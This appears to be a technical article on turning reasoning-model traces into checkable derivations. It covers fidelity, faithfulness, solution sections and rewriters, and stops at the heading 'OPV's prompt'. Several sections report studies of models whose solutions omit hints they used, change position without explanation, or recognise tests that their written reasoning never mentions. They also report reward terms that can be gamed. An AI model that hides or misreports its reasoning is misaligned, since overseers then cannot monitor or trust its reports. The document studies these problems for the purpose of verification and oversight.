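# Extracting clean derivations from exploratory reasoning traces for verification

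## What an exploratory reasoning trace contains and what a checker needs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, often thousands of words, before it answers a question. Its *raw trace*, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought, is the full text of that work, including false starts and corrections. The model then usually writes a shorter explanation and an answer for the user, which together make up the *solution section*.

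Raw traces are hard to check because the steps that support the answer are scattered among guesses and abandoned attempts. Several methods therefore turn a raw trace into a *clean derivation*, a linear argument from the problem's premises to the answer, meant for checking. Some of these methods use a *rewriter*, a second model that writes the derivation from the trace. A *verifier*, which can be a person, a model or a program, then checks the derivation and, if it fails, identifies the first wrong step.

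A derivation is sound if none of its steps is wrong. The model's own reasoning may still have been unsound, because a rewriter can correct errors in the argument while cleaning it up, and a trace can omit what actually led to the answer.

### Why the trace wanders

Reasoning traces are messy mostly because of how models are trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, that is, by trial and reward. The model wrote its reasoning between two markers and then gave an answer. On mathematics problems, a simple program awarded points for matching the *reference answer* (the known correct one) and for putting the markers in the right place. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

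For each question the model made 16 attempts, and each attempt i earned a reward r_i. The training algorithm converted the rewards into "advantages":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

It then made attempts with a positive A_i more likely and attempts with a negative A_i less likely. Each attempt gets a single number for its whole length, so a pointless detour in an attempt that ends well is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and a clear argument with an error in its last line is not reinforced at all.

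The method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The traces grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the model it released to the public, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting a slight loss of performance to make the text more readable.

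Training still optimises the traces of later models largely for the correctness of the final answer, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. To measure how useful such traces are to a weaker reader, they cut 84,396 traces from 12 open models into prefixes, gave the prefixes to small language models, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on this measure. Over the whole set, accuracy and usefulness to the weaker reader had a modest correlation of −0.39. An accurate model can still write useful traces, since Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and came first in usefulness.

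Some of the text in reasoning traces makes no sense to a human reader. The Alignment Forum post *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* covers 14 models, many of which often wrote such passages. Accuracy fell sharply when a model could use only the legible parts of its trace, which suggests that the illegible parts help it reach correct answers. However, across many responses to the same question, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with success.

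A trace can also contain too little. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder for people to monitor than those of earlier models. The Russian business magazine Инк describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in which newer models were increasingly able to solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps.

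Outsiders often cannot get the raw trace. A survey of providers in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) found that in March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave both users and developers only a summary of the trace, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave them the full text. A method that starts from a summary is therefore working with text the provider has already cleaned.

### A small example

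Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers n from 1 to 100 make n(n+1) divisible by 6. It writes a trace that can be summarized in five steps.

- t1. It works out n(n+1) for n = 1 to 9 and finds that 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 work.
- t2. It starts a count by inclusion and exclusion (add up the multiples of one number and of another, then subtract the overlap) and drops it.
- t3. It asserts that two in every three values of n work.
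- t4. It takes two thirds of 100, gets 66.7, and rounds up to 67.
- t5. It sees that n = 100 fails, withdraws 67 and answers 66.

The answer is right. The model never proves t3.

This example contains most kinds of step that researchers find in real traces: a test of cases (t1), a false start followed by a fresh attempt (t2 and t3), a guess (t3), a deduction from the guess (t4), and a check that leads the model to backtrack (t5). Real traces are much longer. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, studied traces that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b wrote for the same set of roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and counted over 200 steps per trace on average. They had another model sort the steps into four kinds: proposing a new line of attack, deducing, verifying and backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3 percent of the DeepSeek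 steps and 22.5 percent of the gpt-oss steps, while deductions made up 62.0 and 74.6 percent. Every one of these traces ended in a correct answer, so exploration is not a sign of failure. The amount of exploration a checker faces depends a good deal on which model wrote the trace.

Many sentences in a trace make no claim that a verifier can check. Chen and colleagues split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences and counted 1,171 that made a checkable claim. The rest were plans or comments on the work.

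The dangerous step in the example is t3, because it looks like any other deduction. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can label such a step as unsupported. It assigns each step one of seven operations: derive a result, assume a hypothesis, verify, prune (close off a branch), confirm an answer, restate, or "meta" (a remark without content). It also keeps a running record of what the model has established, and counts a derivation as unsupported when that record does not permit it. They tested the system on puzzles and planning tasks whose rules a program can apply exactly, and they explicitly exclude mathematical proof from its scope. The definition still fits t3 well, because nine cases do not permit a claim about a hundred.

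Li, Wang and colleagues studied traces from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. On each of three tasks, the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the derivations that the established results did not permit. Those derivations were on the path to most of the wrong answers but few of the right ones. Step t5 is an unhelpful check because the model tests the total but not the pattern that produced it.

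Step t2 is an *off-path step*, meaning that no chain of support connects it to the final answer, so an argument for 66 doesn't need it. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, drew traces from ten models as graphs and computed the share of steps in abandoned branches, which may include correct steps. Among attempts at the same question, a lower share was associated with a higher chance of a correct answer, more consistently than a shorter trace was. When they removed the abandoned branches from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially. So an abandoned step can affect what the model writes next even if no later step cites it. A clean derivation that omits t2 is still a complete argument, but it may leave out a step that influenced how the model reached its answer.

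### People reading raw traces

Few studies have had people read raw traces, and the samples are small. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 participants read three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as plain text and one in each of two interactive layouts that grouped the steps into phases with summaries. The problems were a school arithmetic question, a reading-comprehension question and a logic puzzle. Two researchers who did not know which format had been used graded participants' summaries of the model's strategy from 0 to 2. The median grade was 1.0 for plain text and 1.5 for each layout. Participants also estimated how much of the trace was spent on verification. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the layouts, but the layouts displayed that share on screen. Perceived workload, on a 100-point scale, was 20.5 for plain text and 12.5 for the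 better layout. Reading times did not differ significantly.

The most relevant result for checking is that neither layout made participants better at judging whether the final answer was correct. With plain text, 17 of 18 judged it correctly, compared with 17 and 16 with the two layouts. Felder and colleagues attribute this to easy questions, and they are surely right. Their study is good evidence that structure helps people follow a trace, but it provides almost no evidence about whether structure helps them find an error.

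Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models online, asking them to read a raw trace that contained mistakes, understand it, locate the wrong steps and explain them. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Four could not trace conclusions back to premises because the model kept revising earlier statements. Several resorted to web searches or their own knowledge. This evidence is limited to a few people's reports of difficulty, with no scores for how well they found the errors. The same paper includes 16 interviews about a diagnostic tool that Chen and colleagues built, but these do not measure how the tool compares with raw text.

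A larger study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), collected ratings from 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group read one type of text: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the fact, or short correct traces generated by a program. On a five-point scale for following each step without confusion, raw traces scored 3.46, summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. Readers also rated raw traces the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.87 for summaries.

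In their table, people rated the summaries 4.54 and the raw traces 3.33 on whether the reasoning was free of major gaps. The summaries came from those traces, so they can hardly have contained more of the reasoning. The questions were simple, so a short text may have covered all they needed. Even so, readers seem to mistake a smooth text for a complete one, which should worry anyone who cleans up traces.

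A better format can make even tidy text easier to check. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 125 participants who checked step-by-step solutions rather than raw traces. They did significantly better with interactive formats than with ordinary text, and took about 58 to 60 seconds instead of 65.

### Two ways to clean the example

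A checker needs the steps in order, each shown with its premises, and nothing irrelevant in between. The five-step trace allows at least two such derivations. Version A keeps the unproved pattern and labels it as unproved.

- A1. For n from 1 to 9, calculation shows that 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 work and that 1, 4 and 7 fail.
- A2. Assumed without proof, as in the trace: the pattern of one failure followed by two successes continues up to 100.
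- A3. Two thirds of 100 is 66.7, so the count is 66 or 67.
- A4. The last number, 100, fails, so the count is 66.

Version B supplies a proof.

- B1. Of two consecutive whole numbers one is even, so 2 always divides n(n+1). Hence 6 divides it exactly when 3 does.
- B2. Since 3 is prime, it divides n(n+1) exactly when it divides n or n+1, which means that n leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 3.
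- B3. The numbers 1 to 99 form 33 blocks of three. Each block contains exactly two such n, which gives 66.
- B4. The number 100 leaves remainder 1 and fails, so the count is 66.

Neither version mentions the abandoned count in t2 or gives 67 as an answer. These omissions are acceptable because t2 is off the path and the model withdrew 67. The versions differ at t3. The argument from remainders appears nowhere in the trace, so a rewriter that presents version B without comment has made a *silent repair*, which means fixing an error or filling a gap without disclosing it. A note that the rewriter added B1 to B3 would at least disclose the repair.

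### Validity, fidelity and faithfulness

A derivation has *validity* when every step follows from the premises and earlier steps. Version B has it. Version A lacks it, because A2 does not follow from A1. (Version A does validly prove something weaker, namely that the answer is 66 if the pattern continues.)

An extracted derivation has *fidelity* when it reports the steps and gaps in the raw trace and adds none. Only version A has fidelity, the reverse of the earlier verdicts.

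*Faithfulness* means that the written steps are those the model's answer depended on. Comparing the two versions with the trace cannot settle this, because the trace is also just something the model wrote. If the model got to 66 by extending a pattern from nine cases, version A is faithful despite its invalid step, and version B is not. If the network had in effect worked with remainders all along and only wrote down the pattern, version B is closer to the truth about the model, even though it departs from the trace. If the model remembered the answer from training, neither version is faithful, although A still matches the trace and B is still a proof. If the answer came from an unwritten habit of taking two thirds and rounding down, a derivation that reported this habit would be faithful but would have neither validity nor fidelity.

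There is evidence for both possibilities. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, found that slight changes to the internal activity behind the reasoning text can flip the final answer, so the reasoning does affect the answer. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how researchers at Anthropic translated internal states of the model Claude Opus 4.6 into English during a safety test. The translations showed the model treating the scenario as a probable test, which its written reasoning never mentioned. Finding out which possibility holds in a given case requires experiments that change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

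A quality score for the text cannot replace any of this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output). Both measures are sensible for a raw trace. Among clean derivations, however, version B would probably score higher than version A on coverage because it includes a proof that the model never gave.

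### What each purpose requires

People want clean derivations for at least three purposes, and no single version of the example serves them all.

Someone who wants to trust the conclusion needs only a valid proof. An engineer who has to know whether 66 is correct should prefer version B, whether the proof came from the model, the rewriter or a textbook. The engineer learns from version A only that the answer depends on an unproved pattern.

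Grading or training the model, by contrast, requires fidelity, because the grade has to apply to the model's own work. The grader is measuring validity, so the extraction must be allowed to produce an invalid derivation. A verifier that receives version A correctly stops at A2 and marks the leap. Given version B, it awards full marks for a proof the model did not write, and if those marks are used in training, they reward the model for generalising from nine cases. Fidelity matters less when the derivation is used to train another model, but a polished derivation isn't necessarily better for that purpose either. When Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each type of text in their study, three of the four answered most accurately after training on the raw traces, the type that people had found hardest to read.

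Overseeing the model means watching how it reaches its answers, in order to catch bad habits or bad intentions before they do harm. This requires faithfulness. It also requires fidelity wherever the overseer reads a derivation in place of the trace, since a rewriter can lose what the trace revealed. It doesn't require validity, because the overseer wants to see any faulty step. An overseer could learn from Version A that this model extends patterns without proof, provided that the trace is an honest record. Version B would hide that habit behind a correct proof. The habit does no damage in a counting puzzle, but the same model might next extend a pattern from nine load tests on a bridge.

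## Using the solution the model writes after its thinking

The approach that takes the least compute is to discard the raw trace and check the solution section, which the model has already written. This section is usually short, orderly and addressed to a reader, and using it avoids a separate rewriter that could add or fix errors. For someone who wants a valid proof, this works whenever the section contains enough of the argument to check. Anyone who wants to know how the model reasoned must also assume that the section reports what is in the trace, which is much less likely to hold.

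### How models came to write two parts

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. Its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, wrote its reasoning and its answer as separate parts, but according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the second part contained only the final answer, so a reader had only the trace to check.

DeepSeek-AI therefore had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, write the missing solutions. It gave DeepSeek-V3 the question and the trace, and told it to stay faithful to the trace, show the key steps, add no reasoning steps or conclusions of its own, and not try to solve the problem itself. The text also had to be concise and never mention a "thought process". DeepSeek-R1 learned its format, including the solution section, by imitating thousands of these solutions and the traces paired with them, which people and models had edited for readability.

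The rule against adding steps applied only to DeepSeek-V3 when it wrote those examples. None of the later rewards compared the trace with the solution that followed it, so a solution that departed from its trace was not penalized if the answer was right. On general requests, a reward model scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, because DeepSeek-AI wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

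One sample from the training data shows what such a solution section leaves out. The problem concerns positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) over k from 1 to n, and the task is to find the n for which Sₙ is a whole number. The trace first pictures each term as one segment of a path from the origin to the point (17, n²). It drops this picture and turns to Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for finding extreme values under a constraint. The calculation gives aₖ = 17(2k−1)/n² and therefore Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). Writing m for Sₙ, the model gets

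(m − n²)(m + n²) = 289,

and 289 factors only as 1 × 289 or 17 × 17. The trace rejects 17 × 17 because it would make n zero. The other pair gives n = 12 and m = 145.

The solution section keeps this outline but omits two pieces that are in the trace. It gives the result of the Lagrange calculation without the calculation, and it calls 1 × 289 the "valid" pair without giving a reason for rejecting the other. Neither the trace nor the solution shows that the stationary point found by calculus is a minimum. The abandoned picture would have shown this, since no path between two points is shorter than the straight line, whose length here is √(n⁴ + 289).

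This is only one sample, but DeepSeek-AI used it to teach the model what a good solution looks like. The OPV paper, whose verifier is covered in the next section, likewise found that default solution sections left out crucial steps.

### Training a model to write for a checker

Two projects from late 2025 tried to make the output easier to check by changing what training rewards. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) reorganised the whole output into six labelled parts: a restatement of the problem, a list of facts, a plan, the reasoning, the final answer and a self-assessment. They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, write these parts one at a time for 10,000 mathematics problems. They discarded the outputs with wrong answers and trained models of three sizes on the roughly 8,000 that remained.

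Reinforcement learning on 2,000 further problems followed, 1,400 of which Qwen3-8B had failed. The reward had four equally weighted terms:

R = 0.25 (r_corr + r_struct + r_ref + r_conf)

The first term is 1 for a correct answer, and the second is 1 if every label appears once and in order. The third adds 1/3 for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the reasoning. The last is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is penalized if it states no confidence.

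Sun and colleagues compared the structured models with models that had the same amount of training but were rewarded only for correctness. A language model judge preferred the smallest structured model's reasoning in 72 percent of comparisons. The structured models also acknowledged hints more often. In one test, the prompt contained the right answer and attributed it to a professor. The test measured how often a model acknowledged this hint on problems it solved only with the hint. On AIME problems, the rate was 96 percent for the 4-billion-parameter structured model and 49 percent for its counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain for the 8-billion-parameter model was much smaller, from 82 to 86 percent. The structured models and their counterparts had broadly similar accuracy.

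The reference term is easy to game, since a model can earn it by including three words in its reasoning. Sun and colleagues report that the references fit their context and that corrupting the earlier parts sharply lowers accuracy, so the model seems to rely on those parts. Four people who read ten school arithmetic problems also found that the reasoning nearly always followed the stated facts and plan. Still, no part of the reward depends on whether a step is valid, and the readability judge was told to ignore the correctness of the mathematics. The final-answer part contains only a brief justification, so a checker still has to read the reasoning, including any changes of approach. *ReFIne* produces a better-organised trace but leaves someone else to extract the derivation.

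In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded the proof itself. Their starting model tended to write short, error-prone proofs, and when they asked it to assess its own work, it often rated it correct even though a separate verifier easily found faults. They first trained that verifier on model-written proofs of contest problems, which mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward for predicting a score s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematician's score.

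A verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while listing faults that did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, a "meta-verifier", which graded whether the alleged faults were real and whether they justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by that grade. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

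The proof writer then trained against this verifier. It had to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof, for a reward of

R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) q)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gave itself, and q is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. Suppose the format is right. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the writer calls it perfect, and up to 0.24 if the writer accurately admits its faults. A proof worth 0.5 earns up to 0.62 if the writer assesses it accurately, and at most 0.50 if the writer claims full marks. Only a complete proof that the writer recognises as complete can earn 1.

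The marking instructions also penalise the omissions that make solution sections hard to check. Omitting details reduces the score to 0.5, and a proof that relies on a published result without proving it cannot score 1. Under these rules, the solution to the Sₙ problem would probably score 0.5.

In its highest-compute setting, the system kept 64 candidate proofs for each problem, ran 64 verifications of each, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results are better evidence than the same paper's comparison of single attempts, which the project's own verifier marked.

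*DeepSeekMath-V2* largely removes the need for extraction when the aim is a valid proof. It doesn't encourage the proof to be faithful to the trace, because its reward doesn't compare the two. Given the earlier counting problem, a model trained this way has a strong incentive to guess the pattern in its trace and then write the proof from remainders in its solution. The proof would be the model's own work, but nobody could tell from it that the model had guessed first.

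### Whether the solution restates the trace

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, editing traces and observing the effect on the solution section. They used six open models. Four were small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, here called R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B after their size in billions of parameters. The others were QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen team, and OR1, which is R1-32B with further reinforcement learning. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 88 about global facts from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The main results use traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote, and the researchers repeated the tests with each model's own traces.

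They first tested the trace itself by inserting a misleading step, letting the model continue, and checking the trace's conclusion. Some insertions changed the letters of the answer options, and others altered the chosen option to make it wrong. They wrote each insertion as either an ordinary next step or a correction beginning with "Wait", and placed it near the start, middle or end of the trace. A trace passed if the model explicitly rejected the insertion and kept its conclusion, or accepted the insertion and changed its conclusion to match.

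Average pass rates ranged from 46 to 58 percent on GPQA and from 49 to 68 percent on MMLU, and larger models generally did better. Apparent corrections had more effect than ordinary steps. On GPQA, QwQ passed 40 percent of the time when new letters came as an ordinary step and 69 percent when they came as a correction. In one failure, the inserted step moved "19%" from option B to option C, but QwQ continued without objecting and concluded "B) 19%". A step can therefore go unchallenged in a trace without affecting the conclusion, which is a problem for any method that treats the steps of a trace as the reasons for its answer.

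For the link between trace and solution, Xiong and colleagues changed the trace's conclusion to a wrong option. They did this either with a bare assertion or with a short, plausible argument that GPT-4o mini had written. They then collected two answers, one after the model had written its usual explanation and one with the explanation suppressed. Let x be the question, T′ the edited trace, G the explanation and M the model's answer. The two measures are

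- draft reliance, which is 1 if M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, no explanation) and 0 otherwise;
- draft-answer consistency, which is 1 if the model's answer is the conclusion stated in T′ and 0 otherwise.

The averages, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 48.7 | 39.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| R1-8B | 68.2 | 43.5 | 78.4 | 57.3 |
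| R1-14B | 71.2 | 46.4 | 93.1 | 64.6 |
| R1-32B | 67.1 | 40.8 | 94.5 | 81.8 |
| QwQ | 83.8 | 19.5 | 85.6 | 13.4 |
| OR1 | 66.8 | 29.9 | 78.1 | 49.6 |

On GPQA, suppressing the explanation changed the answer about 30 percent of the time for four of the six models and about half the time for R1-7B. If the explanation only restated the trace, suppressing it would not have this effect, so the model must be doing some of its reasoning in the solution section.

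The consistency figures average over answers with and without an explanation, but writing an explanation first made R1-32B much less likely to agree with the conclusion planted in its trace. On GPQA, when that conclusion was a bare assertion, the model agreed with it 17 percent of the time after explaining itself and 40 percent of the time when it answered immediately. When the trace included a plausible argument for the conclusion, the figures were 43 and 63 percent.

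QwQ has the highest reliance score on GPQA and by far the lowest consistency. Its two answers usually agreed, but they usually weren't the planted ones. A high reliance score therefore does not show that the model accepted the end of the trace. It may have taken its answer from the earlier, unedited part and ignored the planted ending both times.

In some cases, short solution sections explain the high reliance seen on MMLU. R1-14B's solution sections averaged 14 tokens (words or parts of words) on MMLU and 214 on GPQA, while R1-32B's averaged 21 and 315. A 14-token solution leaves little room to reason toward a different answer, and it contains little to check.

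An example from QwQ shows how the paper's measures work. The question asks for a percentage of people in Tunisia as of 2018 and offers the options A (24%), B (39%), C (54%) and D (69%). The trace concludes that the final answer should be B. When the model has to answer immediately, it gives B and then adds that the other options are inconsistent with the reported data. When it can explain first, it cites a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, writes that options "like 39% or higher" are inconsistent with the data for Tunisia, and answers A.

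The two answers differ, so draft reliance is 0. Consistency is 1 for the immediate answer and 0 for the one with an explanation. The longer solution eliminates options neatly and names a source, but someone who saw only that text couldn't tell that the trace had ended on an option that the solution rules out. The immediate answer comes with an equally confident elimination of option A.

These results are limited because the models were small by the standards of early 2025, the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers had planted the conclusions. They point out that departing from a trace that ends in a wrong conclusion can improve accuracy. In the Tunisia example, B appears in the exact wording they used for planted wrong answers, so the switch to A may well have been an improvement. Such a switch is welcome in a proof, but if someone is reading the solution to find out what is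 in the trace, it is a failure whether or not A is right.

### Later tests

A model can write a correct solution after a trace that reaches a wrong answer, at least when the error was planted. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a trace and let the model continue. One trace ended on $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On school arithmetic problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output produced a wrong trace followed by a right answer 55 to 78 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B did so 20 percent of the time, partly because it more often corrected the error openly in the trace.

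The effect almost vanished with unedited traces. On the same arithmetic problems and a harder set of mathematics problems, a wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9 percent of cases, and a right trace led to a wrong answer in at most 0.7 percent. So models can reason to a different answer in the solution section, but they rarely do in ordinary use. When an unedited trace ended in a wrong answer, the solution corrected it no more than about one time in nine, which also weakens the hopeful reading of such departures from the trace. However, Phan and colleagues compared only final answers, so a solution that reached the same number by different steps would count as a match.

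Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a larger test on 12 open models with up to 120 billion parameters and seven kinds of task, including code, law and mathematics. They divided each output into reasoning, explanation and answer, and inserted flawed reasoning that pointed to a wrong conclusion. An output counted as faithful only if it had no unexplained change of position, with or without the insertion, and the insertion changed the reasoning or the answer. A model could depart from its trace if it identified the premise or step it was rejecting, which deals with the objection that a departure can be an improvement.

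By this standard, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because of unexplained changes of position. Mathematics and code, where checking derivations matters, were among the worst areas. Larger models were not reliably more faithful, and adding reinforcement learning to a model that had learned from examples tended to make it less faithful. The 49.7 percent also includes contradictions within the trace, so it is not a failure rate for the solution section alone. Still, it suggests that the problem was not limited to the small models of 2025.

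Reinforcement learning can make traces more revealing without making solutions depend more on them. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models this way and found that, with suitable training data, a monitor reading the traces became better at detecting what had influenced the answer. They attribute the gain mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the trace.

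These findings leave the question open for the strongest commercial models, because their providers often block edits to the trace. When Han and colleagues tried inserting reasoning through an ordinary conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as the user's writing.

Another kind of test checks what the solution omits from the trace, without altering the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of these cases, only in the solution in 0.5 percent, in both in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

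The omission rate was 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but 93.0 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, which did not mention the hint in any of its 819 solutions. The type of hint also mattered, since models acknowledged deferring to a professor fairly often but were much less likely to acknowledge using information they should not have had.

Young detected mentions by searching for keywords. Some of them, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are common words that could appear in a long trace for other reasons, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But keyword matching can hardly explain why GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint, or why two models with the same hints and keywords differ by more than 70 points.

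### When the solution section is enough

The solution section is enough for someone who only needs to trust the conclusion, provided a strict verifier can follow every step from the problem statement to the answer. This is most likely with a model trained to write complete proofs, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. (The section on checking covers how reliable verifiers are when they see only the solution.) A grader can also mark the solution and ignore the rough work, as long as nobody treats the mark as a judgment of the trace. For oversight, the solution is a poor substitute for the trace because it can leave out the influence the overseer is looking for.

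A missing case is often the easiest warning sign to find. The checker lists the possibilities the argument has to cover and looks for each one. In the Sₙ problem, 289 has two factor pairs, but the solution deals with only one.

Phrases such as "one can show", "clearly" and "it is well known" deserve suspicion because they often replace a missing step. Milder wording can do the same. "We find that" introduces the result of the entire Lagrange calculation in the Sₙ solution, and the word "valid" is used in place of a reason for rejecting a factor pair. The phrase may be harmless if the missing step is routine, but the verifier then has to supply that step and is no longer checking only what the model wrote.

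To check that a solution is faithful to the trace, the checker searches the trace for each intermediate result in the solution. A missing result is a warning that the solution may not reflect the model's thinking. For example, if a solution to the counting problem contains the proof from remainders and the trace does not, the model added the proof after its thinking ended, though the proof may still be good. Comparing the last conclusion in the trace with the final answer is even quicker, and would have caught the switch in the Tunisia example. Customers can't do either comparison properly if their provider releases only a summary of the trace.

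When a solution section has a gap, a checker can use the trace to tell whether the model never did the step or only left it out of the solution. In the Sₙ problem, the trace contains the reason for rejecting 17 × 17, so a checker can restore it without adding anything to the model's argument. But it contains no argument that the stationary point is a minimum, so a checker who supplies one is doing work that the model did not do.

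## Having a second model rewrite the trace

A rewriter works from the raw trace, so it can restore steps the solution section left out, such as the Lagrange calculation in the Sₙ problem. But the verifier then reads a second model's account of the reasoning, which may correct errors without saying so. The main safeguard is the rewriter's instructions, and some published instructions make this problem worse.

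The main example is *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The researchers had one model rewrite long mathematical traces as short solutions, which experts then marked. They used the marks to train another model, the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), to find the first wrong step.

### From a trace to a list of steps

The first step is to split the trace into separate pieces of reasoning. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, cut the trace wherever a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me verify" appears. This takes little compute, but the phrases differ between models, and they had to extend their list for two of the five models they studied. The method also misses any change of approach that no listed phrase marks. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, used a language model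 to split each trace into a restatement of the problem, an initial analysis, the attempts at a solution, the checks and the conclusion, and then to separate the attempts from one another, copying the text exactly. Wu and colleagues skipped this stage and let the rewriter divide its own output into steps, which is simpler but leaves no record of which passage of the trace each step came from.

Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter, the general-purpose model that had written the sample solutions for DeepSeek-R1. A capable rewriter can follow a harder argument, but it can also repair more of its errors. When they tried a version of DeepSeek-V3 as a verifier, without a reference answer, it correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 72.8 percent of the time, so a rewriter like this can notice many of the errors it is supposed to copy.

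A rewriter given a whole trace also receives the model's answer, but it doesn't need the reference answer. The OPV prompt takes only the problem and the text to rewrite as inputs. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, gave a standard solution to the model that graded each attempt. Withholding the reference answer from the rewriter is safer when the derivation will be used for checking. A derivation extracted from a wrong trace should end in that trace's wrong answer, and a rewriter given the reference answer may alter the derivation to reach it.

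The rewriter should drop off-path steps and withdrawn results but keep dead ends that belong to the argument. In the Sₙ problem, the rejected pair 17 × 17 looks like an abandoned attempt, but without it the proof covers only one of two cases. The extraction prompt in *ODSA* (Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation, 2026) has a sensible rule that an abandoned route gets a step only when ruling it out is part of the argument.

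Step size matters because the verifier reports errors by step. If a step contains half a page of algebra, a reader who knows its number still has to search for the error. Wu and colleagues asked for 5 to 15 steps, or two or three when the source was very brief. The solutions in their benchmark average about seven steps. The *ODSA* prompt defines a step as a single inference, with the calculation, theorem or case analysis behind it, and limits the whole extraction to about 700 words. To stay within the limit, the rewriter may fold routine calculations into the steps that use them, so a verifier may have to redo arithmetic that the trace contained.

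Rewriters follow length limits only loosely. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to halve the length of short traces by deleting only surplus words. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 76 percent of the text, and GPT-4o-mini kept 60 percent.

Finally, the rewriter needs to mark the steps. OPV's rewriter puts a dividing line between steps but doesn't number them, and the verifier counts them from zero. Linking each step to the passage it came from would be more useful, because a reader could then look up the passage. Jiang and colleagues produce something like this by having a model match every fragment of the trace to the steps of a summary. However, they instruct the model to find a match for practically every fragment, so some of the links are bound to be spurious.

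### OPV's prompt

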